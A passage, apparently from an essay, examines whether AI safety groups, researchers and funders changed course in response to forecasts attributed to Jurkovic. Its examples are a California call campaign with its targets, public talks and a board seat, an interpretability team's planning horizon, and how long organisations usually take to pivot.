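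Ben AI Safety responded by starting a volunteer campaign to get Californians to call their state representatives. The target of 23,552 calls by 1 May 2027 came from a general model of messaging campaigns, adjusted for the state's population, so the exact figure means very little. The campaign planned only 50 calls by 1 December and left almost 60% of the total for the final month. Even if it met its target, legislators would then have about six months to pass a law and bring it into force before Jurkovic's window closed.

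Moses spent a few days studying California politics to decide how to get involved. Christiano gave three days of public talks and called for a pause on algorithmic progress. He also joined OpenAI's board, but he had taken the seat before the interview in which he gave his warning. On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a planning horizon close to Jurkovic's, but the team had been moving towards it for a year.

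None of these actions counts as a pivot in response to the November forecasts, because in none of them did an organisation both cite the forecasts as its reason and move staff or money. Three weeks is very little time to do that. 80,000 Hours spent more than a year discussing whether to narrow its advice before announcing the change, and MIRI published its book more than two years after its first *TIME* article. An organisation that changed course at either speed would finish after Jurkovic's deadline. Funders can move faster, as Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval showed, but the people they fund would still have to persuade a company or a legislature before the end of 2027.
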